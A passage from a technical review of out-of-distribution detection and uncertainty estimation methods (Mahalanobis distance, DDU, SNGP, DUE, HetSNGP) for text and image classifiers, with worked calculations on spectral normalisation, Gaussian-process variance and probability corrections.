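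The perfect scores on changes of source are less impressive than they look, because a detector could separate newsgroup posts from single sentences by length and layout, without using their content. Detecting a change of source is also not always useful, since a classifier may perform well on the new texts, as RoBERTa did on the Yelp reviews. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits applications that should decline all OOD inputs.

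Keeping the pre-trained features unchanged can also reduce classification accuracy. In Uppaal and colleagues' test, training only the head reached at most 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. They recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between accuracy and detection. With one training method, the AUROC for detecting the reasoning sentences fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. A bot could instead use an untouched copy of the model to detect changes of topic and a fine-tuned copy to classify requests and detect new types of request, but this would take about twice the computation.

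Early stopping is hard to tune without OOD examples. On the bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.775 for the Mahalanobis distance and a classification accuracy of 89.8%, using OOD examples from a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Ren and colleagues report the same peak AUROC, but early in fine-tuning, when accuracy was only 84.0%. By the end, the AUROC had fallen to 0.559. Fort and colleagues' two figures therefore probably come from different stages of training, so a user could not have had both at once. In a convolutional network on the same data, the AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose with accuracy and then levelled off, which makes it the safer choice when no OOD examples are available.

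These text results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. They don't show how well the same scores work on features from today's much larger language models. Those models usually generate text from left to right and have no classification marker like BERT's, so a developer must choose which token and layer should represent the message.

### Estimating the covariance

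To use the Mahalanobis distance, the developer has to estimate a shared covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates. A bank with five examples of each of 50 request types has only 250 messages, which can vary around their class means in at most 200 directions. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, so the developer has to add a small constant to its diagonal or drop some directions. Even with more messages, the inverse magnifies errors in the directions with the least variation.

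Podolskiy and colleagues found that simpler versions of the distance were more stable when they reduced the amount of training data. One version measures the distance to a single mean for all classes, which removes the need for labels. They still found the full covariance matrix worthwhile on CLINC150, where Euclidean distance, which ignores the covariance, did much worse.

Adjusting the covariance estimate can also help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its adjustment raised the average near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798 on a small convolutional image network. The adjustment also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations between features are hard to estimate.

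### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) agree with the SNGP paper that the hidden layers need a constraint to prevent feature collapse, and they apply spectral normalisation to residual networks. But they keep the ordinary dense head and argue that a Gaussian process is unnecessary once the features are well behaved.

After training, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and adds them together to estimate how common a feature vector is:

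q(h) = Σ_c π_c × N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here, π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's mean and covariance. A low q(h) indicates an unfamiliar input, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities separately measures ambiguity. With both measures, a bot could ask the customer to clarify "It still hasn't arrived" and pass the medicine question to a human.

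Mukhoti and colleagues object that SNGP's final probabilities mix these two kinds of uncertainty, although this does not apply to its variance.

They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs:

| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
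| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the plain network's accuracy of 96.0% and was close to the ensemble with a single pass. It scored higher than SNGP on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-100. The comparison used the entropy of SNGP's predictions rather than its variance. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise place DDU among the best methods for detecting OOD inputs with little compute.

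The table doesn't show how much spectral normalisation contributes, because DDU differs from the plain network in both its training and its score. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared networks using handwritten digits as the familiar data and clothing images as OOD. The densities of the two groups overlapped in two older networks but separated in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The older networks also lacked residual connections, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation either.

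Pre-training might make the constraint unnecessary. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2022) describes two ways to prevent feature collapse. One ties distances between features to distances between inputs, as SNGP and DDU do. The other gives the network an extra task that forces it to keep more information about the input. BERT's pre-training resembles the second approach, since predicting a missing word requires information that a banking classifier could discard. But fine-tuning drops that task, so the protection may not last.

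DDU would also need changes to work on a typical chatbot. It fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, which is manageable for CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class. CLINC150 has about 100 training messages per request type, far too few to estimate an invertible 768 × 768 matrix for each. Sharing one matrix across the classes would solve this, but the score would then be close to an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on a spectrally normalised network.

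## Does spectral normalisation preserve distance inside a transformer?

Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them, so SNGP relies on the residual form x + g(x) to stop the hidden layers from shrinking distances too far. Liu and colleagues justify this with a proposition from earlier work on deep networks. The proposition is correct, but most of its assumptions do not hold for BERT. The only matrix that SNGP normalises in BERT is also outside the residual blocks that the proposition covers.

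### The residual-block proposition

Suppose each block of a network computes x + g(x), and g has a Lipschitz constant of α. If two inputs x and x′ are a distance d apart, g's outputs for them then differ by at most αd. The difference between the block's outputs is:

(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The first part has length d and the second has length αd at most. If the two parts point the same way, their lengths add up to (1 + α)d. If they point in opposite directions, at least (1 − α)d remains. Each further block can multiply the distance by another factor in this range, so after n blocks:

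(1 − α)ⁿ × d ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ × d

This is the bi-Lipschitz condition, and its lower bound rules out feature collapse if α is below 1. The formal statement also allows α = 1, but the lower bound is then zero. The journal version adds that the input and the hidden representation must have the same number of dimensions.

BERT has 24 residual branches, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network in each of its 12 layers. The table shows what the proposition guarantees for 24 branches.

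| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 17,000 |
| 0.95 | 6 × 10⁻³² | 9 million |

With α = 0.5, two messages that start 10 units apart could end up as little as 0.0000006 units apart or as much as 168,000. The network is bi-Lipschitz in both cases, but the shrinkage factor in the first is about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so the result would be barely distinguishable from a complete collapse. An α of 0.03 would give a useful guarantee, but each branch could then change a distance by only 3%, which leaves little room for learning.

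These bounds are worst cases, in which all 24 branches shrink or stretch the same difference as much as they can. If each branch instead added a change at right angles to the existing difference, distances would grow by a factor of about 15 overall at α = 0.5. The proposition can't rule out that a transformer collapses unfamiliar messages, but the wide bounds don't show that it does.

For text, the existence of the two constants means even less. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 32 tokens per message has a finite number of possible inputs. Any function that gives each input a different hidden representation is therefore bi-Lipschitz, with the smallest and largest factors by which it scales the distance between two inputs as its constants, so only the size of the constants matters.

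### The feed-forward and attention branches

In the argument for spectral normalisation, g is one weight matrix followed by an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most the matrix's spectral norm. BERT's feed-forward branch has two matrices with the GELU activation between them, and GELU's slope reaches about 1.129. If both matrices had a spectral norm of 0.95, the bound on the branch would be 0.95 × 1.129 × 0.95 = 1.02, which is slightly too large for the proposition to apply. Norms of 0.9 would lower the bound to 0.91.

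Attention is harder to control because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021).

An example with one number per token shows why. Let token i give token j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ), and let its output be the weighted average of all the tokens. Take three tokens with the values 0, R and −R. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is 0. The table shows what happens when that token's value changes slightly.

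| R | First token moves from 0 to | Its output moves from 0 to | Stretching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.76 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 57.5 | 5,750 |

When R grows tenfold, the stretching factor grows a hundredfold, because the distant tokens magnify the small movement twice, once when the layer computes the weights and again when it averages the values. Limiting the query, key and value matrices individually would reduce the factor for a given R, but a larger R would restore it. Spectral normalisation of these matrices therefore can't give attention a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

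BERT's attention layers have bounded inputs because layer normalisation gives each vector a length of √768, or 27.7, before applying a learned scale and offset. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, though possibly very large. BERT divides each attention score by 8, so if we ignore the learned scale and offset, the bound on the effect of a token's query on its attention weights is the product of the norms of the query, key, value and output matrices, multiplied by 768/8 = 96. With all four norms at 0.95, this bound is 78. Reducing it to 0.5 would require norms of about 0.27. Real messages may never come near the worst case, in which a token divides its attention equally between vectors pointing in opposite directions.

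Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove sharper bounds in *How Smooth Is Attention?* For n tokens in a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant of attention grows no faster than √n, and this rate is accurate for sequences of reasonable length. Another bound, for very long sequences, doesn't depend on n. Their experiments with BERT and GPT-2 support the theory. The constant still depends on the weights and the size of the region, so these results don't guarantee that it is below 1.

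A developer could try to force the pre-trained matrices under the limit anyway. BERT's matrices are already close to the limit or above it before training. Their initial entries come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. Random matrices of this kind have an expected spectral norm of about 0.98 at 768 × 768, the size of the attention matrices, and 1.46 at 768 × 3,072, the size of the feed-forward matrices.

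Training can raise the norms much further. If the query and key matrices in one layer had each reached a hypothetical norm of 10, rescaling both to 0.95 would multiply the attention scores by 0.095², or about 0.009, ignoring the bias terms. For two tokens whose scores had differed by 5, the first token's weight would fall from 148 times the second's to only 1.05 times. A layer that had learned to pick out one important word would then average over nearly all of them. A limit that suits a new network could therefore erase much of what a pre-trained one has learned.

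### Layer normalisation and pooling

Layer normalisation removes a vector's mean and overall scale. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so two vectors that were 34 units apart become identical. BERT applies it after each residual sum, so each step computes LayerNorm(x + g(x)), but the proposition covers only x + g(x).

Little is lost when a vector has 768 coordinates, but the guaranteed lower factor is still zero, however small α is.

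Layer normalisation can also stretch distances. The vectors (1, 1, 1.001) and (1, 1.001, 1) are 0.0014 apart, but after normalisation they are 3 apart, about 2,100 times as far. The coordinates within each vector are almost equal, so layer normalisation divides by a tiny standard deviation.

Many later transformers compute x + g(LayerNorm(x)) instead. This restores the residual form, but α must then include any stretching by the normalisation. These models also usually normalise the vectors again after the last block.

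Pooling violates the requirement that the input and output have the same number of dimensions. For a 32-token message, BERT's last layer outputs 32 vectors containing 24,576 numbers in total, but the classifier uses only the 768 numbers at the classification marker. No continuous function can map every point in a 24,576-dimensional space to a different point in a 768-dimensional space, so pooling must map some different points to the same one.

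Liu and colleagues accept this, calling strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". They cite earlier work showing that a large reduction in dimension can still approximately preserve distance.

That reply is correct but incomplete. A random projection from 24,576 dimensions to 768 typically changes the distance between two given points by less than 3%. But a random projection ignores the labels, whereas fine-tuning rewards a network for discarding whatever doesn't help predict them. The training objective may therefore be a greater threat to distance preservation than the number of dimensions.

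### Distances between tokens and differences in meaning

Even a perfect guarantee would apply to distances between the network's input vectors, which can be small even when a single word reverses a message's meaning. The upper bound then limits how far apart the network can place "My card is now active" and "My card is not active". Liu and colleagues call this case distance expansion, because the messages differ more in meaning than in wording.

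They call the opposite case distance contraction. "I can't find my card" and "The bank card has gone missing" share only the word "card", but they express the same request. The classifier should bring the two messages together, but the lower bound limits how close they can get. Putting "please" at the start of a message barely changes its meaning, but it moves every later token by one position, so a position-by-position comparison would show differences almost everywhere.

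Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalisation applies the same limits in every direction. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, can instead teach it which changes matter. They claim that spectral normalisation has the advantage of covering the whole input space without extra data or expert knowledge, but they accept that its guarantee is looser.

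### The one normalised matrix in BERT

None of these difficulties directly affects the SNGP version of BERT, because Liu and colleagues normalised only the pooler, not the 24 residual branches. The pooler computes tanh(Wh + b), where h is the vector at the classification marker. It doesn't add h back to the result, so it isn't a residual block.

Without that addition, the argument for a lower bound fails. Limiting W's norm to 0.95 stops the pooler from increasing distances, but W could still map some directions to zero. In BERT, SNGP therefore constrains a layer that the proposition doesn't cover and doesn't constrain the branches that the constraint was meant for.

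The constraint could still help by keeping the inputs to the pooler's tanh function small. Tanh flattens out for large inputs, so it maps 3 and 6 to almost the same value (0.995 and 0.99999). If a smaller W reduced those inputs to 0.6 and 1.2, the outputs would be 0.54 and 0.83. In the 2020 experiments, layer normalisation before the GP layer removed the overall scale of the pooler's output, so this effect on tanh may be most of what spectral normalisation contributed. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits BERT's structure better than the proposition does.

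Liu and colleagues left the other layers alone because they considered pre-trained BERT already good at preserving distance, but this reason concerns BERT before fine-tuning. SNGP's training then updates all of BERT's layers for 40 epochs, and Uppaal and colleagues found that one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning was enough to rearrange RoBERTa's features almost completely. Finding out whether the fine-tuned model still preserves distance requires measurement, since the proposition doesn't establish it.

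### What normalisation added in convolutional networks

The better evidence on spectral normalisation comes from convolutional networks, where Liu and colleagues normalised the hidden layers and tested each part of SNGP separately. The table shows the AUROC for OOD detection, averaged over ten runs. The scores for photographs use the maximum softmax probability.

| Familiar data; OOD data | Plain network | Normalisation only | GP layer only | Both (SNGP) |
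|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100; house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Known bacteria; later discoveries | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

For photographs, nearly all the improvement came from the GP layer. Normalisation alone changed the AUROC by 0.002 at most. Adding it to the GP layer lowered the AUROC on house numbers by 0.004 for the CIFAR-10 network and raised it by 0.011 for the CIFAR-100 network, which is less than the reported variation of about 0.02 between runs. Normalisation helped more with the bacterial DNA, where it raised the AUROC by 0.018 both with and without the GP layer.

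The small differences on house numbers may still be real, because they recur when Liu and colleagues combine the GP layer with other methods:

| GP layer combined with | Change from normalisation, CIFAR-10 network | Change from normalisation, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Ensemble | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| AugMix data augmentation | −0.002 | +0.015 |

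The signs are the same in all four comparisons, which suggests that normalisation slightly harms the network trained on ten classes and slightly helps the one trained on 100. A network with 100 classes might benefit more from smoother features, but two datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

The last row also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim that normalisation adds less once AugMix is in use because both methods help to preserve distance. For the CIFAR-100 network and house numbers, normalisation added slightly more with AugMix than without it.

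The 2020 version of the paper showed a much larger benefit, measured by AUPR. For the CIFAR-100 network, neither spectral normalisation nor the GP layer helped alone, but together they raised the AUPR on house numbers from 0.882 to 0.923 and on CIFAR-10 from 0.745 to 0.801. The theory predicts this pattern, since it requires both conditions. For the CIFAR-10 network with a GP layer, adding normalisation raised the AUPR on house numbers from 0.976 to 0.990.

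The two versions differ in more than the metric. The 2020 results use the Dempster–Shafer score:

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k))

Here K is the number of classes and z_k is the logit for class k. The score is high when all the logits are low, and for a fixed number of classes it ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score. The journal version reports that this score generally works better, with an AUROC of 0.984 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Spectral normalisation may affect the size of the logits more than it affects the softmax probabilities.

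The networks also changed. The plain CIFAR-10 network classified 72.9% of corrupted images correctly in 2020 and 79.0% in the journal version. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the calibration error of the network with only a GP layer fell from 0.064 to 0.034. Part of normalisation's earlier benefit may therefore have come from compensating for a less well-tuned GP layer. The later results are a better guide to what normalisation adds to a strong baseline, although they may understate its value for scores that use the size of the logits.

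Neither set of results tests the proposition directly. The image networks used a norm bound of 6, far above the limit of 1 that the proof requires. Liu and colleagues noted in 2020 that a constant below 1 is sufficient but not necessary for preserving distance, and raised the possibility that some other mechanism is involved.

### Does stronger regularisation help more?

If preserving distance caused better uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should steadily improve them, at least until it began to harm accuracy. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits with different strengths of regularisation. They then rotated the digits by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each network's uncertainty separated its correct predictions from its mistakes.

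The clearest benefit came from training the network to reconstruct its input from the hidden representation, a method that doesn't use distances. The strength of this requirement had a correlation of 0.76 with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and a rank correlation of 0.96. For DUQ's gradient penalty, the correlation was −0.83, so a stronger penalty went with worse estimates.

The figures for spectral normalisation were 0.58 with SNGP and −0.30 with DDU. The signs are hard to interpret because a smaller norm bound means stronger regularisation, and it is unclear whether the calculation reversed the scale to account for this. But both methods use the same constraint, so the opposite signs suggest that the constraint's effect depends on how the model computes uncertainty from the features.

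Postels and colleagues conclude that the strength of distance-based regularisation does not correlate strongly with either OOD detection performance or calibration. They suggest this is because the regularisation relies on straight-line distance between inputs, which means little for images. That criticism applies at least as much to sentences.

The experiment is limited evidence about transformers because its networks had only three hidden layers of 100 units, and the paper describes them as ordinary multilayer perceptrons. Without residual connections, spectral normalisation would give no lower bound on distances, so a weak relationship would not be surprising. The result still weakens the general claim that a tighter norm bound gives better uncertainty estimates.

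### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

To give attention a finite Lipschitz constant, Kim and colleagues replaced its dot product with the squared distance between the query and the key, and made both use the same weight matrix. They proved that the constant is finite and used this attention in a model that predicts text one character at a time. The shared matrix makes the method hard to apply to BERT, as it does for Chen and Li's Gaussian-process attention.

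*LipsFormer* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) also changes the normalisation step in transformers for images. It subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This removes the cause of the extreme stretching in the earlier example and keeps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) apart. The design is meant to make training more stable, so its results don't show whether it would improve OOD detection.

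*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much accuracy a strict bound can take away. Newhouse and colleagues limited the norms of the weight matrices throughout training instead of rescaling a finished model. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, a transformer with 145 million parameters, slightly larger than BERT, correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴ to match the ordinary model's accuracy.

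That number is an upper bound, found by multiplying the worst cases of all the layers, as in the calculation for BERT. The true constant may be far smaller. But the bound shows how far a competitive language model was from having a useful certificate, even when its training enforced one from the start.

A bound of this kind also limits only stretching, so even a much tighter one would not rule out feature collapse.

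## Does the Gaussian-process variance track unfamiliarity?

Even if the hidden layers work as intended and place the medicine question far from every banking message, the GP layer can still fail to give it a higher variance than a routine request. This can happen if the layer's kernel has the wrong scale, the model is too confident about its training messages, or the layer has too few random features. The figures below for these failures are calculated from the layer's formulas, not measured in experiments.

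### The scale of the kernel

An RBF kernel gives two hidden vectors h and h′ a similarity of exp(−‖h − h′‖² / (2ℓ²)), where ℓ is a length scale. The similarity is close to 1 when the vectors are much less than ℓ apart and close to 0 when they are several times ℓ apart.

After layer normalisation, hidden vectors have a length of about √768, or 27.7. Two unrelated vectors are roughly at right angles, so they are about √(2 × 768) = 39.2 apart. The table shows the similarity of such a pair, and of two closer pairs, at three length scales.

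| Pair of messages | Cosine of the angle | Distance | Similarity, ℓ = 1 | Similarity, ℓ = 2 | Similarity, ℓ = 27.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same wording | 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Same type of request | 0.9 | 12.4 | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.90 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 39.2 | 3 × 10⁻³³⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 0.37 |

With ℓ = 1, a new lost-card message has almost no similarity to the lost-card messages in the training data, so an exact Gaussian process would give it the maximum variance, the same as the medicine question. If the length scale is far too long, such as ℓ = 277, even unrelated messages have a similarity of 0.99, so the variance is close to zero everywhere.

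The simplest remedy is to divide each vector by √768 before applying the kernel, which is equivalent to setting ℓ to 27.7. The medicine question then has a similarity of 0.37 to every training message. Even an unlimited number of mutually unrelated training messages would lower its variance by only 37%, while a message with close neighbours in the training data could lose nearly all its variance. Another common choice is to set ℓ to the median distance between training vectors.

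With Liu and colleagues' default of ℓ = 2, the hidden layers have to adapt to the kernel during training. If the normalised vectors have length 27.7, the network would have to bring two messages within about 5 degrees of each other for a similarity of 0.5. It could also learn a smaller scale in the layer normalisation. A model that classifies held-out messages well must have made an adjustment of this kind, because the GP layer computes its mean logits from the same random features as its variance.

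High accuracy is therefore evidence against a length scale that is far too short, but not against one that is too long. If the predictions come from an ordinary dense head and the developer adds a GP only for the variance, accuracy is not evidence about the length scale in either direction. If the pre-trained network is frozen, the hidden layers can't adapt, so the developer has to set the scale by hand.

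Copying a length scale from one implementation to another is also risky. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) divides the squared distance by a "length scale" λ, so its λ = 2 corresponds to ℓ = 1 here. The printed formula also omits the minus sign needed for similarity to fall with distance.

### Confident training examples

SNGP weights each training message by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so a classifier that fits its training messages almost perfectly may barely reduce the variance near them.

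The size of the effect depends on the ridge factor s and the kernel amplitude σ², which affect the variance in SNGP's formula only through the ratio s/σ². For BERT, s is 0.001 and the amplitude is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.01 if "amplitude" means σ² and 0.1 if it means σ. The table gives the variance of a new message that has the same hidden vector as a group of training messages, assuming the precision matrix is an exact sum over the data.

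| Training messages at that point | Total weight | Share of maximum variance, ratio 0.01 | Share of maximum variance, ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ambiguous messages, p = 0.5 | 5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 clear messages, p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 9% |
| 100 clear messages, p = 0.999 | 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| None nearby | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The 20 ambiguous messages reduce the variance much more than the 100 clear ones. A routine lost-card report could therefore have a higher variance than "It still hasn't arrived", as if it were less familiar. Further training makes this worse, because it raises p from 0.99 to 0.999 without adding messages.

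The Laplace approximation is working correctly here, but uncertainty about the size of a logit is different from not having seen such messages before.

Some implementations give every example a weight of 1, as Liu and colleagues' formula for regression does. The 100 clear messages then reduce the variance to at most 0.1% of its maximum, however confident the model is about them. This suits OOD detection because the variance now depends only on where the training messages lie. However, it is no longer the variance of the classifier's posterior, so using it to correct the probabilities is less justified.

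Tuning the amplitude on held-out messages can compensate for part of the problem, because a larger σ² lowers the ratio. Increasing σ² raises the maximum variance in proportion but hardly changes the variance where the data already constrain the logit well. Liu and colleagues explain the amplitude's small effect on OOD detection by saying that it multiplies every score by the same number. This is therefore only approximately true, even when the score is the variance.

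### Too few random features

A layer with 1,024 random features represents every message with 1,024 numbers. If the training messages constrain all 1,024 directions, the variance is low everywhere, including far from the data. Researchers call this problem variance starvation. An exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel avoids it because it isn't limited to a fixed number of directions.

It arises from the small errors in the approximate kernel, which also cause the ripples in Liu and colleagues' one-dimensional test. One error is harmless, but the errors add up over many training messages. If the training messages are spread evenly over all 1,024 directions, 15,000 of them reduce the variance of an unrelated message as much as about 15 exact copies of it would (15,000/1,024 ≈ 15).

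If s/σ² were 0.01 and every example had a weight of 1, the variance far from the data would be 0.07% of its proper value. If every example had a weight of 0.0099, which corresponds to p = 0.99, the variance would be about 6% of its proper value. Confidently classified examples therefore make variance starvation less severe, but only because they contribute so little information.

Fine-tuned features are usually more favourable than this, because messages of the same type cluster together. If 150 request types form 150 tight clusters, they occupy about 150 of the 1,024 directions, and an unrelated message keeps about 85% of its maximum variance. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an unrelated image could keep as little as 2%. Familiar images might still have lower variance, so the ranking could still be correct, but the variance would be too small to correct the probabilities properly. Liu and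 colleagues used 1,024 features for ImageNet and reported accuracy, calibration and log loss on it, but not OOD detection.

Too few random features can also hide a length scale that is too short. With such a length scale, an exact Gaussian process would give nearly every new message the maximum variance, which is easy to notice. With too few random features, the variances are still about equal but can be far below the maximum. Low variance on familiar messages therefore doesn't show that the layer works unless the variance is higher on unfamiliar ones.

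### Inducing points and DUE

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which van Amersfoort and co-authors introduced in 2021, avoids random features. It keeps the constraint on the hidden layers but uses a variational Gaussian process with inducing points. These are m learned positions in the space of hidden vectors, and the model learns a Gaussian distribution over the logits at those positions. The variance for a new vector h is:

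k(h, h) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

The vector k holds the similarities between h and the inducing points, K holds the similarities among the inducing points, and S is the learned covariance of the logits at those points. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would disappear if those logits were known exactly. The third adds back the uncertainty that remains about them.

When h is far from every inducing point, the entries of k approach zero and the variance returns to its maximum, k(h, h), however much training data there is. Inducing points therefore prevent variance starvation far from the data, but they don't help if the length scale is wrong.

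Liu and colleagues found in a one-dimensional test that a variational Gaussian process's predictions away from the data also depended on the positions of its inducing points, though they say a more modern version might fix this. They describe the results of such methods on small image datasets as encouraging, but think the methods need too much computation for tasks with as many classes as ImageNet.

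### HetSNGP and noisy labels

Fortuin and colleagues address a different gap in SNGP, which has no separate term for noise in the labels. Their method, heteroscedastic SNGP (HetSNGP), computes the logits in two steps. A Gaussian process first produces a vector f, whose variance should grow with distance from the data. The model then adds random noise whose covariance depends on the input:

Σ(x) = V(x)V(x)ᵀ + a diagonal matrix

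V(x) has one row per class but only a few columns, so it stays manageable with thousands of classes. It can represent which labels people often confuse, such as similar breeds of dog. The noise term should be large for "It still hasn't arrived", while most of the variance for the medicine question should come from f.

During training, the model samples only the label noise and keeps the output weights at their current best values. For predictions, it samples both the noise and the weights, applies softmax to each draw and averages the results. When Fortuin and colleagues combined the two kinds of uncertainty in other ways, the part of the network that predicts label noise tended to account for as much of the uncertainty as possible.

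On ImageNet, HetSNGP raised accuracy from SNGP's 75.7% to 76.9%, but the calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.033, the same as for a plain network. On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 42.8% and the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.085. Modelling label noise therefore improved accuracy but worsened calibration, which was SNGP's main advantage on this dataset.

In the OOD test, networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 performed at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.499 for HetSNGP, 0.493 for SNGP and 0.506 for a plain network. Liu and colleagues report about 0.80 for both SNGP and a plain network on the same pair of datasets. Such a large gap for a plain network suggests a difference or error in the evaluation, so these results are weak evidence about HetSNGP.

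HetSNGP uses the same random features and the same p(1 − p) weight as SNGP, so both of those problems remain. Fortuin and colleagues suggest inducing points or an exact Gaussian process as improvements, and mention DUE as a possible replacement for the SNGP part. For OOD detection with HetSNGP, it is probably better to rank messages by the variance of f alone, because the total variance is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar messages.

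### From a Gaussian over logits to probabilities

To turn uncertain logits into probabilities, the model has to average the softmax output over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. This average has no exact formula. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) explain where SNGP's mean-field correction comes from and propose a different output function.

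The correction starts from Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function that gives the probability when there are two classes. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the average of Φ(x) is exactly Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). The factor π/8 in SNGP's formula comes from rescaling the input of Φ so that its slope at zero matches the logistic function's slope of 1/4.

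With softmax, the mean-field formula makes further approximations, including one that fixes the competing logits at their means. Suppose two classes have independent logits with means of 2 and −2, each with a variance of 10. Their difference has a mean of 4 and a variance of 20, which gives the first class a probability of 79%. The mean-field formula uses a variance of only 10 and gives 86%, so in this case it reduces confidence too little.

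Another shortcut is to average the numerator and denominator of softmax separately, which replaces each exp(z) with its average, exp(μ + v/2). When the classes in SNGP share a covariance matrix, they all have the same variance, so the factor exp(v/2) cancels. The model's confidence on the medicine question then stays the same however large the variance is.

Mucsányi and colleagues instead apply Φ or the logistic function ρ to each logit separately and divide by the total. With ρ, the probability of class c is approximately:

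p_c = ρ(μ_c / √(1 + (π/8)v_c)) / Σ_j ρ(μ_j / √(1 + (π/8)v_j))

For three classes with logits of 4, −4 and −4, the first gets a probability of 96% when the variance is zero and 75% when it is 10. Each average is exact with Φ and approximate with ρ, and dividing each average by their total is a further approximation. The network also has to be trained with a binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so an existing SNGP model trained with softmax can't switch to the new formula without retraining.

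Mucsányi and colleagues also derive a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of class probabilities) from the same means and variances. This lets them compute measures such as mutual information without sampling. Drawing 1,000 samples would add about 7% to the time for one pass on a ResNet-50 image network, so the time saved matters most for small models.

The new outputs were tested with SNGP, last-layer Laplace and a classifier that learns the variance of its logits. On ImageNet, the best version of each method with Φ or ρ had a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC than softmax, with no loss of accuracy. The three best combinations for OOD detection scored between 0.632 and 0.639, and none of them used SNGP.

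Those AUROCs come from a test in which the "OOD" images were ImageNet photographs with the mildest level of blur, noise or similar damage. The classes were all familiar, so the test doesn't show which method would recognise an unfamiliar one. The training loss accounts for part of the improvement, since binary cross-entropy helped even networks that computed no variance.

A formula can also score better than the average it approximates. For last-layer Laplace with the logistic function, the formula's calibration error was 0.010, compared with 0.015 when Mucsányi and colleagues averaged 1,000 samples. Sampling should be closer to the true average, so the formula's approximation error probably happened to cancel another error in the model.

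### Which score to use

An SNGP model provides several scores for ranking messages. The variance does not depend on which class the model predicts. The maximum softmax probability depends on the mean logits, and also on the variance if the developer applies the correction. The Dempster–Shafer score depends on the overall size of the logits and is high when all of them are low.

Maximum softmax probability and the Dempster–Shafer score can disagree. Suppose a ten-class model gives one image logits of 10 and 9 for two classes and 0 for the rest. The maximum softmax probability is 0.73, which suggests uncertainty, but the Dempster–Shafer score is only 0.0003 because the two large logits count as strong evidence for both classes. A second image has a logit of 1 for one class and −10 for the others. Its maximum softmax probability is 0.9998, but its Dempster–Shafer score is 0.79 because none of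 its logits is large.

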